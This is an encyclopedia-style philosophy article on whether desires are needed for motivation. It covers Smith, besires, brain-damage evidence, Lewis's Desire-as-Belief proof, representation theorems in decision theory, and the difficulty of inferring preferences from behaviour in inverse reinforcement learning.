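Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, defended the opposite view. Gibbons (2009), in *You Gotta Do What You Gotta Do*, sets out his argument in this way:

1. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state with which the world must fit.
3. Being in a state with which the world must fit is desiring.
4. So having a motivating reason involves having a desire.

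A motivating reason is a state of mind that explains what an agent does, unless some other reason overrides it. Smith contrasted it with a normative reason, which is a fact about what it would be desirable to do. Suppose someone wants to buy a Picasso but doesn't realize that the painting in front of him is one. He has a normative reason to buy it but no motivating reason.

Smith used this distinction to answer Nagel, arguing that someone who expects to want milk tomorrow has a normative reason to buy some today, not a motivating one. Gibbons finds this answer puzzling. Even if the expectation is false and buying milk is not desirable, the expectation can make it reasonable to go to the shop. If it also causes the person to go, it seems to be a motivating reason. Smith could insist that a motivating reason must include a desire, but Gibbons says this would make the theory trivially true,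 since it would amount to the claim that reasons involving desires involve desires.

Nagel could accept all four steps. Their conclusion is that the man in the shop has a desire, which Nagel never denied, and none of them concerns where the desire came from. Philip Pettit complained in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith had not made clear the central issue between the two sides and had given no argument that would settle it.

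May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, also thinks that opponents of Hume can grant much of what Smith says. They can agree that every intentional action needs a desire, and that beliefs don't have a desire's direction of fit. They need only add that a belief can produce a desire without containing one. *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007) explores a related position that Nagel described but did not adopt, in which all motivation involves desire but people can use reason to assess their desires.

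May adapts an example from Stephen Darwall. Roberta grew up comfortably in a small town. At university she sees a film about the hardships of textile workers in the southern United States and comes to believe that she ought to help. Because of this belief, she spends a few hours a week promoting a boycott of one company's goods. Neil Sinhababu, a Humean, says that Roberta's shock at the film is evidence that she already wanted other people not to suffer. May replies that we can imagine a similar case in which she had no such desire, and that Humeans must explain why such a case is impossible.

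A Humean could say instead that Roberta has always wanted to do whatever is right, and that the film only told her what that was. May thinks this departs from how people ordinarily explain their actions. When Charlie Crist, a governor of Florida, proposed to pardon the singer Jim Morrison, he said he was doing it simply because he thought it was the right thing to do. But people also say they took an umbrella because it was raining, and nobody concludes that they had no desire to stay dry. Gibbons agrees that taking an umbrella makes sense only given certain other states of mind, but he thinks that a person who believes they ought to do something can reasonably act on that belief without a prior desire. Everyday explanations can't show that he is right, because people often leave out what they take for granted.

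Gibbons also attacks the premise that only desires are states that the world must fit. Like Sobel and Copp, he gives counterexamples to Smith's definition of desire, and he suspects that the idea behind it is just that desires dispose people to act and beliefs don't. That may be true, but it can't support the Humean theory because it is what the theory claims.

The argument also depends on "fit" meaning the same thing throughout. If a state with which the world must fit is just a state that disposes a person to bring something about, then having a goal plausibly involves such a state, but Smith still has to show that no belief can be a state of this kind. If such states are desires by definition, an opponent can deny that having a goal always involves one.

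### States that are both belief and desire

In 1986 J. E. J. Altham introduced the word "besire" for a single state that is both a belief and a desire. If such states exist, one could motivate a person without a separate desire. Smith called the idea "plain incoherent". Suppose a walker has a besire that the path is clear, and then sees a fallen tree across it. On Smith's definition, her besire would tend both to disappear, as a belief does, and to endure, as a desire does.

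Law (2007) replies in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that a single state can be subject to two kinds of "ought". Suppose someone offers a man a fortune if he can believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and he succeeds. The evidence gives him a reason to give up the belief, but he also has a financial reason to keep it. He both ought and ought not to keep it, without contradiction, because one "ought" concerns his interests and the other concerns evidence. Law concludes that a state with a single content could have both directions of fit. The example shows that such a state would not be contradictory, but it doesn't show that any exist. The man's state is still only a belief, and having a reason to keep it doesn't make the belief motivate him to act.

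Margaret Little avoided the contradiction by giving the state two contents, so that one state could be both a belief that helping is right and a desire to help. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, makes the same point with the belief that adultery is wrong. A husband with this belief would give it up if he found a decisive reason to think it false, but the belief also disposes him to be faithful. It doesn't dispose him to make adultery wrong, as it would have to if the state had only one content.

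This answers the charge of incoherence, but Smith also argued that besires are implausible. If a person can lose the desire to help and go on believing that helping is right, a Humean will say that she had two states all along. Someone who believes in besires must therefore hold that no one can have one part without the other. May doesn't have to accept this, because a cause can exist without producing its usual effect.

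Bromwich thinks that every belief, moral or not, disposes people to act as if it is true. She imagines Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. When a colleague asks whether she knew this, Margot shakes her head. She later says she hadn't realised that any marine turtles were becoming extinct, and when she opens an article about flatbacks, she doesn't expect it to call them endangered. It is hard to see in what sense she believes it. But we expect Margot to nod partly because we assume that she wants to answer truthfully. A Humean can therefore accept that beliefs come with such dispositions and still say that people act on them only if they have suitable desires.

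### Depression and the loss of motivation

Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* that people can lose the motive to do something and still judge that they ought to do it. He relied on Michael Stocker's observation that various kinds of depression can remove people's motivation without changing what they value. Suppose a depressed woman still judges that she ought to visit her sick brother but has no inclination to go. If this describes her correctly, her judgment and the motive she lost were separate states.

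Little replied that such a person may not see the situation as a virtuous person does. McDowell had held that nobody can share a virtuous person's view of what a situation requires and yet see no reason to act on it. The woman may agree that she ought to go, for instance, without appreciating how lonely her brother is. This could be true, but it needs evidence besides her staying at home. If every failure to act counts as a failure to see, nothing could show that the view is wrong.

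Bromwich objects that Smith merely asserted that depression leaves judgment intact. She cites clinical studies in which depressed people had irrational thoughts and took an unduly negative view of themselves, their surroundings and their future. These studies cast doubt on Smith's description, but they don't show that depressed people lose their moral judgments. The woman could, for example, still believe that she ought to help her brother and still want to, but no longer believe that a visit from her would do any good. A Humean would also expect her to stay at home in that case.

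### Patients with frontal brain damage

Some philosophers have looked for better evidence in patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Such patients often keep a normal IQ but behave badly towards others and make poor decisions. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies used these patients to argue against the view that moral beliefs are intrinsically motivating. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *moral judgment and motivation* describes a strong version of that view, on which anyone who makes a moral judgment must have some motivation to follow it, even if they act on a different motive.

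Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, describes EVR, a patient whose case Eslinger and Damasio published in 1985. EVR's reasoning was intact, but he needed two hours to get ready for work, and on some days he did nothing but shave and wash his hair. He couldn't keep a job and didn't learn from his mistakes. In 1990, Damasio, Tranel and Damasio reported that patients like him did not show automatic bodily responses to social stimuli. In 1991, Saver and Damasio reported on one patient who behaved badly after similar brain damage but could still recall and use social knowledge.

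Researchers have also given these patients the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player chooses cards from four decks for real or pretend money. Two decks have higher rewards but much higher penalties. People without the damage preferred those decks at first, then switched to the safer ones after being penalised. The patients kept preferring the risky decks. Damasio suggested that they were still sensitive to penalties but preferred immediate rewards. Their choices would also fit a failure to learn which decks lose money over time, so the task alone does not show whether the damage affected what they wanted or what they knew.

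Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, proposes that this damage disconnects moral thinking from the brain systems for emotion and motivation. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who have trouble forming new memories but keep memories from before their injury. She thinks patients who learned right from wrong before the damage likewise keep their moral beliefs but are no longer motivated by them.

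Roskies says that Kennett and Fine, in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*, object that the patients may lack moral concepts, or may call things wrong only in the sense that other people call them wrong. They also suggest that the patients may be motivated. Bad conduct doesn't rule this out, because a stronger impulse could regularly override a weak motive to do right.

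Michael Cholbi accepts that the patients understand moral concepts but doubts that they believe the moral claims they reason from, since they might only be reasoning hypothetically. Roskies replies that someone who accepts only that selling people is wrong *if* enslaving them is wrong cannot say whether selling people is wrong. The patients answer such questions the way other people do, so they must accept some moral claims outright. Cholbi also argues that the patients' difficulty in understanding other people makes their reports of their own beliefs unreliable. Roskies answers that their difficulty is with other people's emotions, and that they pass standard tests of whether someone understands that another person has a false belief.

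The bodily evidence is harder to interpret. Yang, in *Normative Judgement, Normative Motivation and the Case of VM Patient*, questions whether the patients' judgments in the experiments were sincere, and doubts that skin conductance is a good measure of motivation. Skin conducts electricity better when a person sweats, so it can indicate emotional arousal. But an experienced nurse may be fully motivated to clean a wound and still feel calm while doing it.

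Jasser points out that patients like EVR neglect their own interests as well as other people's, so they seem to have trouble acting on judgments about what they should do in general, not just on moral judgments. She also suggests that their moral understanding is incomplete, because they have difficulty applying abstract moral claims to their own decisions and are insensitive to the difference between moral rules and conventions. Roskies, citing Saver and Damasio's study, says the patients don't seem to have lost this distinction. If Jasser is right, their moral knowledge is less intact than their answers to moral questions suggest.

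If Roskies is right, the patients are evidence that an injury can change what moves people without changing what they believe about right and wrong. They are not evidence that such beliefs can change while motivation stays the same, and they are evidence only about people who already have moral knowledge. Roskies also reports that people who suffer this damage early in life fail to learn moral concepts. A person may therefore need a working connection between thought and emotion to acquire moral knowledge, even if she can later keep the knowledge without it.

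The patients are a problem for anyone who thinks that moral beliefs are besires, but not for May, who says only that beliefs can produce desires. Roskies holds that in healthy people, moral beliefs cause motivation because of how the brain is wired, and she mentions no prior desire. A Humean could reply that the wiring is itself a standing desire to do what is right. May warns against stretching "desire" to cover a mere disposition to pass from one mental state to another. That would again make the Humean theory nearly true by definition, and no evidence about the brain could count against it.

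## Lewis's proof that desires are not beliefs about what is good

If Roskies is right, a brain injury can separate moral belief from motivation. The philosopher David Lewis argued that one proposed link between the two cannot hold even in perfectly rational people, because the link conflicts with the mathematics of learning from evidence.

In *Desire as Belief* (1988), Lewis defended the Humean view that people are "moved entirely by desire". He imagined an opponent who describes your philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your affable, fair-minded old friend. Meane is the opposite, but a little better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. The opponent concludes that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replied that people are moved by cold desires, such as the desire to hire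 the best candidate, as well as warm ones.

The opponent can accept cold desires and say that they just are beliefs about what is good. Lewis expressed this suggestion as an equation and tried to refute it.

### The equation

Let A be any proposition, such as that a town will build a footbridge. Let A° be the proposition that A would be good. C(A) is a person's credence in A, and V(A) is how much she desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale is partly a matter of convention. According to the thesis that Lewis called Desire-as-Belief, every A has a corresponding A° such that, for any rational person,

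V(A) = C(A°)

So if a resident is 70 per cent confident that a footbridge would be good, she desires one to degree 0.7. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) stress that A° is fixed "once and for all". It is the same proposition for everyone, and it doesn't change when the resident changes her mind.

### How learning breaks it

The proof needs the idea of conditional probability. The probability of B given A is the share of A's probability that belongs to cases where B is also true:

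C(B | A) = C(A and B) / C(A)

On the standard Bayesian account, someone who learns A and nothing else replaces her credence in each proposition B with C(B | A).

Lewis also assumed that learning A does not change how much a person desires A, a premise now called Invariance. He used the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey's measure of desire, on which the value of A is an average of the values of the ways A could come true, weighted by their probabilities given A. If the footbridge might be stone or steel, its value is a weighted average of the values of a stone bridge and a steel one. The weights are probabilities given that the town builds a bridge, so learning that it will build one does not change them. The average therefore stays the same, provided that the person's values for complete outcomes do too, a condition Williams (2010) makes explicit in *Counterfactual desire as belief*.

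Write C_A and V_A for her credences and desires after she learns A. The derivation is:

1. V(A) = C(A°), by the thesis.
2. V_A(A) = C_A(A°), by the thesis again, since she is still rational.
3. C_A(A°) = C(A° | A), by the rule for learning.
4. V_A(A) = V(A), by Invariance.
5. So C(A° | A) = C(A°).

The last line means that A and A° are probabilistically independent, so learning that the town will build the bridge must not change the resident's credence that a bridge would be good. Because the steps apply to any rational person's credences, A and A° must stay independent whatever she learns.

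They do not. Suppose she first thinks the four cases equally likely. An engineer she trusts then tells her that if the town turns the bridge down, it will be turning down something good. She takes this to rule out only the last case, so she learns only that at least one of A and A° is true.

| Case | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The town builds it, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
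| The town builds it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town does not build it, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town does not build it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the remark, her credence that a bridge would be good is 1/2, both unconditionally and given that the town builds one. Afterwards, her unconditional credence is 2/3, but her credence given that the town builds one is still 1/2, because the first two cases remain equally likely. The thesis implies that she now desires the bridge to degree 2/3 but would desire it only to degree 1/2 on hearing that the town will build it. Invariance implies that this news would not change how much she desires it.

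Lewis gave this simpler form of the argument in *Desire as Belief II* (1996), having decided that his original proof was "needlessly complicated". Hájek and Pettit point out that requiring desire and belief only to be nearly equal, or proportional, does not help, because learning can move the two numbers far apart. The thesis can survive for a person who gives some of the four cases zero probability from the start, but Williams thinks its defenders have already lost the argument if it holds only for such people.

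### Supposing that A is true

The resident's credence given that the town builds the bridge stayed at 1/2 throughout. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed using this conditional credence in the equation:

V(A) = C(A° | A)

Lewis's proof does not apply to this version, because supposing A a second time changes nothing. This version is also arguably a better account of desire. To work out how much to hope for a bridge, the resident should consider how good it would be if the town built it, rather than how good it might have been in cases where the town refuses.

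Lewis answered in 1996 that Price's equation is a disguised form of another one:

V(A) = C(G | A)

Here G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Some possibilities are specific enough to settle every question, including what is good. Given that such a possibility is actual, the credence that it is good must be 1 or 0 and the same for everyone, so by Price's equation every rational person values it at that same number. If G is true exactly when one of the possibilities with value 1 is actual, then averaging the values of the ways A could come true gives C(G | A).

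Everyone who satisfies this equation ultimately wants the same thing, G, and they disagree only about how likely various events are to bring it about. Lewis called this "not the right form of anti-Humeanism", but he did not try to refute it. Someone who agrees with Nagel that indifference to other people's pain is a mistake may be content with this form.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, replies that G could differ from person to person, so two rational people with the same credences could want different things. This preserves free combination, but a Humean will ask what makes one person's G differ from another's. Since their credences are the same, the difference seems to lie in their basic desires.

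Campbell also argues that using the four cases begs the question. If Desire-as-Belief is true, he says, the credence in A° must always equal the credence that something good happens, given A. But any two propositions divide the possibilities into the same four cases, even if some of them have no probability. Campbell can escape the example only by denying that A° is an ordinary proposition, but in Lewis's thesis it is one. Lewis had also argued in 1976 that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way.

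Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, offered a version that allows for degrees of goodness. He held that a rational person desires a thing in proportion to its expected goodness. For example, if a bridge is equally likely to have a goodness of 10 or 2, she desires it to degree 6. Broome showed that this is consistent with decision theory, and thought that both Humeans and their opponents should accept it. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, found that it can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

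### Good news and good results

In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) questioned Lewis's measure of desire. Jeffrey's V measures how welcome the news of A would be, which can differ from how much good A would do. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a smaller sum. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. News that she will take only the closed box is welcome, because it suggests that the million is there. But her choice cannot put it there, and taking both boxes gets her the smaller sum as well.

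Lewis thought that people should choose by what their acts would cause, as causal decision theory recommends, and so take both boxes, but he kept V as his measure of desire. Byrne and Hájek objected to this split between desire and rational choice, and it does seem odd that someone could desire an act, all things considered, and yet rationally do the opposite.

If desire measures results, Invariance can fail. Suppose the player thinks it 50 per cent likely that the million is in the closed box. Taking only that box is then worth half a million to her. When she learns that she will do this, she becomes almost sure of the million, and the value of the act rises to almost a million. The fourth line of Lewis's derivation is therefore false.

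Williams replies that the proof still works for people who already know what depends on what. A player who has looked inside the closed box learns nothing about its contents from her own choice, so for her the two measures of desire agree. Since the thesis is supposed to hold for every rational person, one counterexample like her would be enough to refute it.

Williams finds one version of causal decision theory that escapes Lewis's proof. It measures an act by what would happen if the agent did it, and reads "A is good" as "if A were so, something good would happen". He objects that its recommendations can be terrible. Suppose the devil offers you one sweet if you refuse to play a game and two if you play, but playing sends you to hell if a very long series of coin tosses comes up all heads. On some theories of such conditionals, it is simply true that the coins would not all land heads,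 so this version ignores the risk of hell and recommends playing. Someone could reject those theories instead, but Williams expects similar trouble wherever a theory departs from the known chances.

### A "good" that shifts with the speaker

Hájek and Pettit let A° vary with the person and with her state of mind. On a simple subjectivist theory, "a footbridge would be good" means "I approve of a footbridge", so it expresses different propositions when different people say it. After the engineer's remark, the resident's words "a bridge would be good" might express a new proposition, in which her credence is 1/2. The equation would then apply to this new proposition rather than the old one, in which her credence has risen to 2/3.

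Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it "too easy", because as long as a person's credences cover enough of the range from 0 to 1, the strength of any given desire will equal the credence of some proposition. Hájek and Pettit answer that the shift need not be arbitrary, since several established theories of ethics imply it. Many consequentialists, for instance, think that the right act for a person is the one with the most expected good, which depends on her credences.

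The subjectivist version does little to help Hume's opponents. If "good" means "I approve", the belief that a bridge would be good is a belief about the resident's own attitude, and she might hold it because she already wants a bridge. Her degree of belief also need not match the strength of her desire, since she may be certain that she approves only mildly. The consequentialist version avoids both problems better, because what a person expects to do most good depends on more than her own wishes. But its defenders need a further reason to think that her desire will follow her belief about what is right.

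### Separating facts from values

Bradley and List's *Desire-as-belief revisited* (2009) keeps the original equation and Invariance but limits what a person can learn. It describes each possible world by a pair of states, one containing all the facts and the other everything about what is good. If the probability of each pair is the product of the two states' probabilities, learning a pure fact never changes a belief purely about value. A and A° then stay independent, and Lewis's contradiction does not arise.

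The engineer's remark mixes fact and value, so it falls outside this limit. Bradley and List say that a person who learns something mixed has no reason to accept Invariance. The remark makes the resident certain that the bridge would be good if the town rejects it, but only 50 per cent confident that it would be if the town accepts it. News that the town will build it should therefore make her less confident that it would be good, and it is no surprise if she also wants it less. Lewis could answer that V(A) already supposes that the town builds the bridge. But then her desire should be compared with a credence of 1/2, as in Price's equation, rather than the 2/3 that Lewis's thesis uses.

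Bradley and List's construction has a narrow scope. Whether a footbridge would be good depends on facts such as how often the river floods, so the claim that it would be good is not purely about value. They concede that the least objectionable version of their thesis covers only complete descriptions of the facts, and few people have desires about anything so detailed.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject Invariance. In Jeffrey's theory a tautology always has the same value, because it is never news. Any other proposition's value approaches the tautology's as the proposition becomes certain. If you are almost sure that you will survive today, hearing that you will is hardly exciting, although hearing the opposite would be devastating. Lewis's argument holds the values of complete outcomes fixed, whereas Jeffrey's scale holds the value of the tautology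 fixed. On Jeffrey's scale, a student who reads that she has passed no longer desires to pass. But if Desire-as-Belief holds on that scale, her confidence that passing is good must also change when she reads her result. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this kind of change and attribute it to the scale, since her ranking of outcomes need not change.

They also give a counterexample to the simple equation that does not rely on Invariance. Ann and Bob fall off a boat and will drown without help. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and equally certain about Bob. You also want both of them saved about twice as much as you want either one saved. The equation implies that your credence that saving both would be good is almost 2, but credence cannot exceed 1. The equation treats strength of desire as confidence, but a person can be equally confident that a small thing and a great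 thing are good.

### Causes without equations

Given Invariance and the usual rule for learning, Lewis's theorem shows that for any ordinary proposition A, there is no single proposition A° such that every rational person's credence in A° equals her desire for A, before and after anything she might learn. The theorem also rules out besires if their strength as beliefs must equal their strength as desires in this way.

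A belief can cause a desire without matching it in strength. In May's example, Roberta's belief that she ought to help textile workers could have produced her desire to help even if the desire was weaker than her confidence in the belief, or faded while her confidence grew.

The equation would not have refuted Hume even if it had been true, because, as Bradley and Stefánsson point out, it concerns what rationality requires, not what moves people. Even Smith allowed that rationality might require certain beliefs and desires to go together. A rational person could keep her desires in line with her beliefs about the good while the two remained separate states.

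The department member who votes for Meane may therefore have acquired a cold desire to do so by coming to believe that it would be good. A Humean who thinks an earlier desire must have helped produce this one needs an argument other than Lewis's theorem.

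## Whether choices reveal what an agent believes and what it wants

Lewis's proof compares how strongly a person desires something with how confident she is that it would be good, and takes both numbers as given. Anyone watching the department vote for Meane would see only the vote, not the beliefs and desires behind it. But several decision theorists have tried to show that a person's choices, taken together, determine both what she believes and what she wants.

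### Measuring belief with bets

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a method for inferring a person's beliefs and desires from their choices. It starts with an event that the person thinks is as likely as not and doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin landing heads. Suppose Rosa would rather spend Saturday at the sea than at home. An observer offers her a choice between two bets. One gives her the sea if the coin lands heads and home if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. If she has no preference between the bets, she must think heads as likely as tails.

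The observer can then use the coin to measure her desires. He sets the value of the sea at 100 and the value of home at 0. If Rosa is indifferent between visiting a museum and tossing the coin for the sea or home, the museum is worth 50 to her. If she is indifferent between seeing a film and tossing the coin for the museum or home, the film is worth 25.

With these utilities, he can measure her credence in other things. He offers to take her to the sea if the local candidate wins an election and to leave her at home otherwise. If she finds this exactly as attractive as the film, and *q* is her credence that the candidate will win, then

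25 = *q* × 100 + (1 − *q*) × 0

so *q* is 0.25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that Ramsey gave neither a full proof nor much detail of how one would go. All the same, *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls his solution to the problem of measuring belief in many ways "unsurpassed".

The statistician Leonard Savage fully proved a similar result in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He distinguished states of the world, which the agent can't control, from outcomes, which she cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state. Savage defined belief in terms of preference, so Rosa thinks one event more likely than another if she would rather have a good prize depend on it. His axioms include requirements that she can rank all acts consistently and that the size of the prize doesn't affect which event she bets on. If her preferences satisfy the axioms,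 exactly one probability function represents her beliefs, and her utilities are fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit.

### An umbrella on a rainy day

Ramsey's method works for the election because Rosa presumably enjoys the sea as much whoever wins. It would not work for rain, because she might find a trip to the sea that she gets only if it rains almost worthless, even if she were sure that it would rain. To measure her credence, the observer has to assume that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. Savage's theorem depends on the same assumption, that an outcome has the same utility in every state.

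Without that assumption, the observer can't separate Rosa's beliefs from her desires. Suppose she is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. He might think that she gives rain a probability of 1/3, rates carrying the umbrella and staying dry at 60 in any weather, and rates leaving it behind at 0 if she gets wet and 84 if she doesn't. Then:

EU(take) = 1/3 × 60 + 2/3 × 60 = 60

EU(leave) = 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 84 = 56

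He might think instead that she cares only half as much about what happens to her on rainy days. He then halves the utilities for rain and doubles its probability relative to dry weather, from odds of 1 to 2 to odds of 2 to 2:

EU(take) = 1/2 × 30 + 1/2 × 60 = 45

EU(leave) = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 84 = 42

Rosa takes the umbrella on either account. The change multiplies the expected utility of every act by 3/4, so no other choice between acts of this sort would distinguish the accounts either. Expected utility is a sum of products of probability and utility, and her choices depend only on those products. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane examined this problem in a 1990 paper on state-dependent utilities.

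Savage's axioms do not rule out the account on which rainy days matter less. The axiom called State Neutrality requires that learning which state is actual doesn't change the order in which Rosa ranks outcomes. This holds on both accounts, since she prefers being dry to being wet whatever the weather. Savage proved that only one probability function fits her preferences, but only on the assumption that each outcome is worth the same *amount* to her in every state. Her preferences can't show whether that assumption is true. As *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* points out, a theorem can yield a unique probability function without guaranteeing that the function measures the agent's confidence.

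Describing outcomes more fully to avoid this problem conflicts with Savage's requirements. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome could be "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, so the agent would have to rank an act that produces lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. He also requires constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. One of these would bring total bliss for everyone even in a state where a meteor has wiped out humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that in 2018 Gaifman and Liu obtained essentially Savage's result with only two constant acts. This makes the theory more realistic, but an observer still has to assume that each act's outcome is worth the same in every state.

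### Confident of success or afraid of failure

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, avoids these impossible acts. Jeffrey treated acts, states and outcomes as propositions, each with a probability and a value. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved which preferences fit this theory. One of the axioms, Averaging, requires that if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" is no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse.

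Another axiom, Impartiality, lets an observer compare some of an agent's probabilities. Suppose Rosa is expecting a parcel from one of three relatives. She would be equally pleased if it came from Ann or Ben, and more pleased if it came from Carl. If she is also indifferent between hearing "it's from Ann or Carl" and "it's from Ben or Carl", she must think Ann and Ben are equally likely senders. If she thought Ann was more likely than Ben, "Ann or Carl" would give her less hope that it was Carl than "Ben or Carl" would. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom is less obvious than the others, writing that it "is there because we need it".

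This test works only for propositions that are equally good. When propositions differ in value, many pairs of probabilities and values fit the same preferences. If P and V fit, so do

P′(A) = P(A) × (*c*V(A) + *d*)

V′(A) = (*a*V(A) + *b*) / (*c*V(A) + *d*)

for any numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that meet three conditions:

- *ad* − *bc* > 0, which keeps the propositions in the same order of preference.
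- *c*V(A) + *d* > 0 for every possible A, which keeps its probability positive.
- *c*V(T) + *d* = 1, where T is a tautology, which keeps the probability of a certainty at 1.

Consider a job applicant who gives success and failure a probability of 1/2 each and values them at 1 and −1. Let *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1/2 and *d* = 1. The probability of success becomes 1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4, and its value becomes 1 ÷ 3/2 = 2/3. The probability of failure becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and its value becomes −1 ÷ 1/2 = −2. The formula works for mixed propositions too, such as one that also mentions a coin toss she doesn't care about:

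| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Success, or failure with the coin landing heads | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |
| Success or failure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Failure | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

The order is the same in both columns of values, and the overall average is still 0, because 3/4 × 2/3 equals 1/4 × 2. So the applicant may be unsure whether she will get the job and care equally about success and failure, or she may be fairly confident but dislike failure three times as much as she likes success. With *c* = 0.98, she would be 99 per cent sure of success, and failure would have a value of −50. In this example, an observer can give success any probability strictly between 0 and 1 and find values to match. He can't identify her actual probability by requiring outcomes to have the same utility in every state, because Jeffrey's theory doesn't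 separate outcomes from states.

If V has no upper or lower bound, *c* must be 0, because otherwise *c*V(A) + *d* would be negative for some propositions. The probabilities are then unique. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* distinguishes this case from the one where transformations like the applicant's are possible. But it would be strange if we could tell how confident she is of getting a job only because other prospects are unboundedly good or bad.

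James Joyce obtained a unique answer by adding a separate "more likely than" relation to the theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. This is a sensible repair, but the added relation describes what the agent believes and doesn't come from her preferences.

### Probability as a measure of caring

Abram Demski (2018), in *Probability is real and value is complex*, shows the transformation as a rotation. He draws an event with probability P and value V as an arrow whose horizontal length is P and whose height is P × V, so its slope is V. If two events can't both happen, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for the event that one or the other happens. Rotating all the arrows together changes the events' probabilities and values but keeps the arrows in the same order by angle, so the order of preference stays the same.

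Demski concludes that probability and utility are "meaningless in isolation". He suggests thinking of probability as a "caring measure" of how much an agent cares about what happens in particular possible worlds. On this view, the question of whether Rosa thinks rain is unlikely or just cares less about rainy days may have no answer.

One of Demski's examples suggests a reply. A traveller has to choose between two paths. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. She thinks the two worlds are equally likely, and she goes left because more is at stake in the world with the city. In the account rotated by 30 degrees, she still prefers left, but her going left is evidence, at odds of about three to one, that she is in the world with the swamp. Demski accepts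 that this is counterintuitive. An observer would have good reason to reject the rotated account, because a sensible traveller wouldn't treat her choice of path as evidence about where the city is. But that reason depends on an assumption about what sensible people believe, since her choices fit both accounts equally well.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

These theories all assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They discuss inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what people do and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to how good each action is in each situation. A "planner" is whatever turns the reward into a policy, and it includes all of a person's skill and biases. A planner *p* and a reward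 *R* together fit a person's behaviour when *p*(*R*) = π, where π is her policy.

Any reward can fit any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

Take a woman who plays chess and usually loses. The natural account is that she wants to win and plays badly, but three degenerate accounts also fit:

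- She wants nothing. Her reward is always 0, and her planner would produce the same moves whatever the reward.
- She wants to make exactly the moves she makes. Each of them earns 1 and every other move earns 0, and her planner always chooses the move with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid exactly the moves she makes. Each of them earns −1 and every other move earns 0, and her planner always chooses the move with the lowest immediate reward.

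The natural account also has a reversed version, in which she wants to lose but is so bad at losing that she sometimes wins.

McCarthy and Dennett expected that a preference for economical explanations would rule out most rival interpretations of a complex agent. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument runs as follows:

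1. A program that produces a planner and a reward needs only a short addition to produce the policy, so no account that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program that produces the policy needs only a short addition to produce any of the degenerate accounts.
3. So the degenerate accounts are among the simplest that fit.
4. The reversed account is about as simple as the natural one, because it only adds two minus signs.
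5. The natural account is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it includes details of the person's biases that her policy doesn't settle.

The paper supports the last step only with informal arguments. In one experiment it cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to specify how much of each price came from her tastes and how much from the digits. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds about their own. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the natural account is the single symbol "0". The paper argues that reasonable languages aren't like this.

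Even if the last step is wrong, we can't use simplicity to tell whether the chess player wants to win or to lose. This matters to anyone designing a machine to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the machine does, she might have a reward function by which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Asking, correcting and interfering

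Asking the chess player whether she wants to win doesn't settle the question, because her answer is also behaviour. Someone who thinks she wants nothing can say that her planner produces the words "I want to win" just as it produces her moves. To learn what she wants from her answer, the observer has to assume that she usually knows what she wants and says so. This is reasonable in a friendly game, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that something as trivial as the order of the questions can affect what people report about their values.

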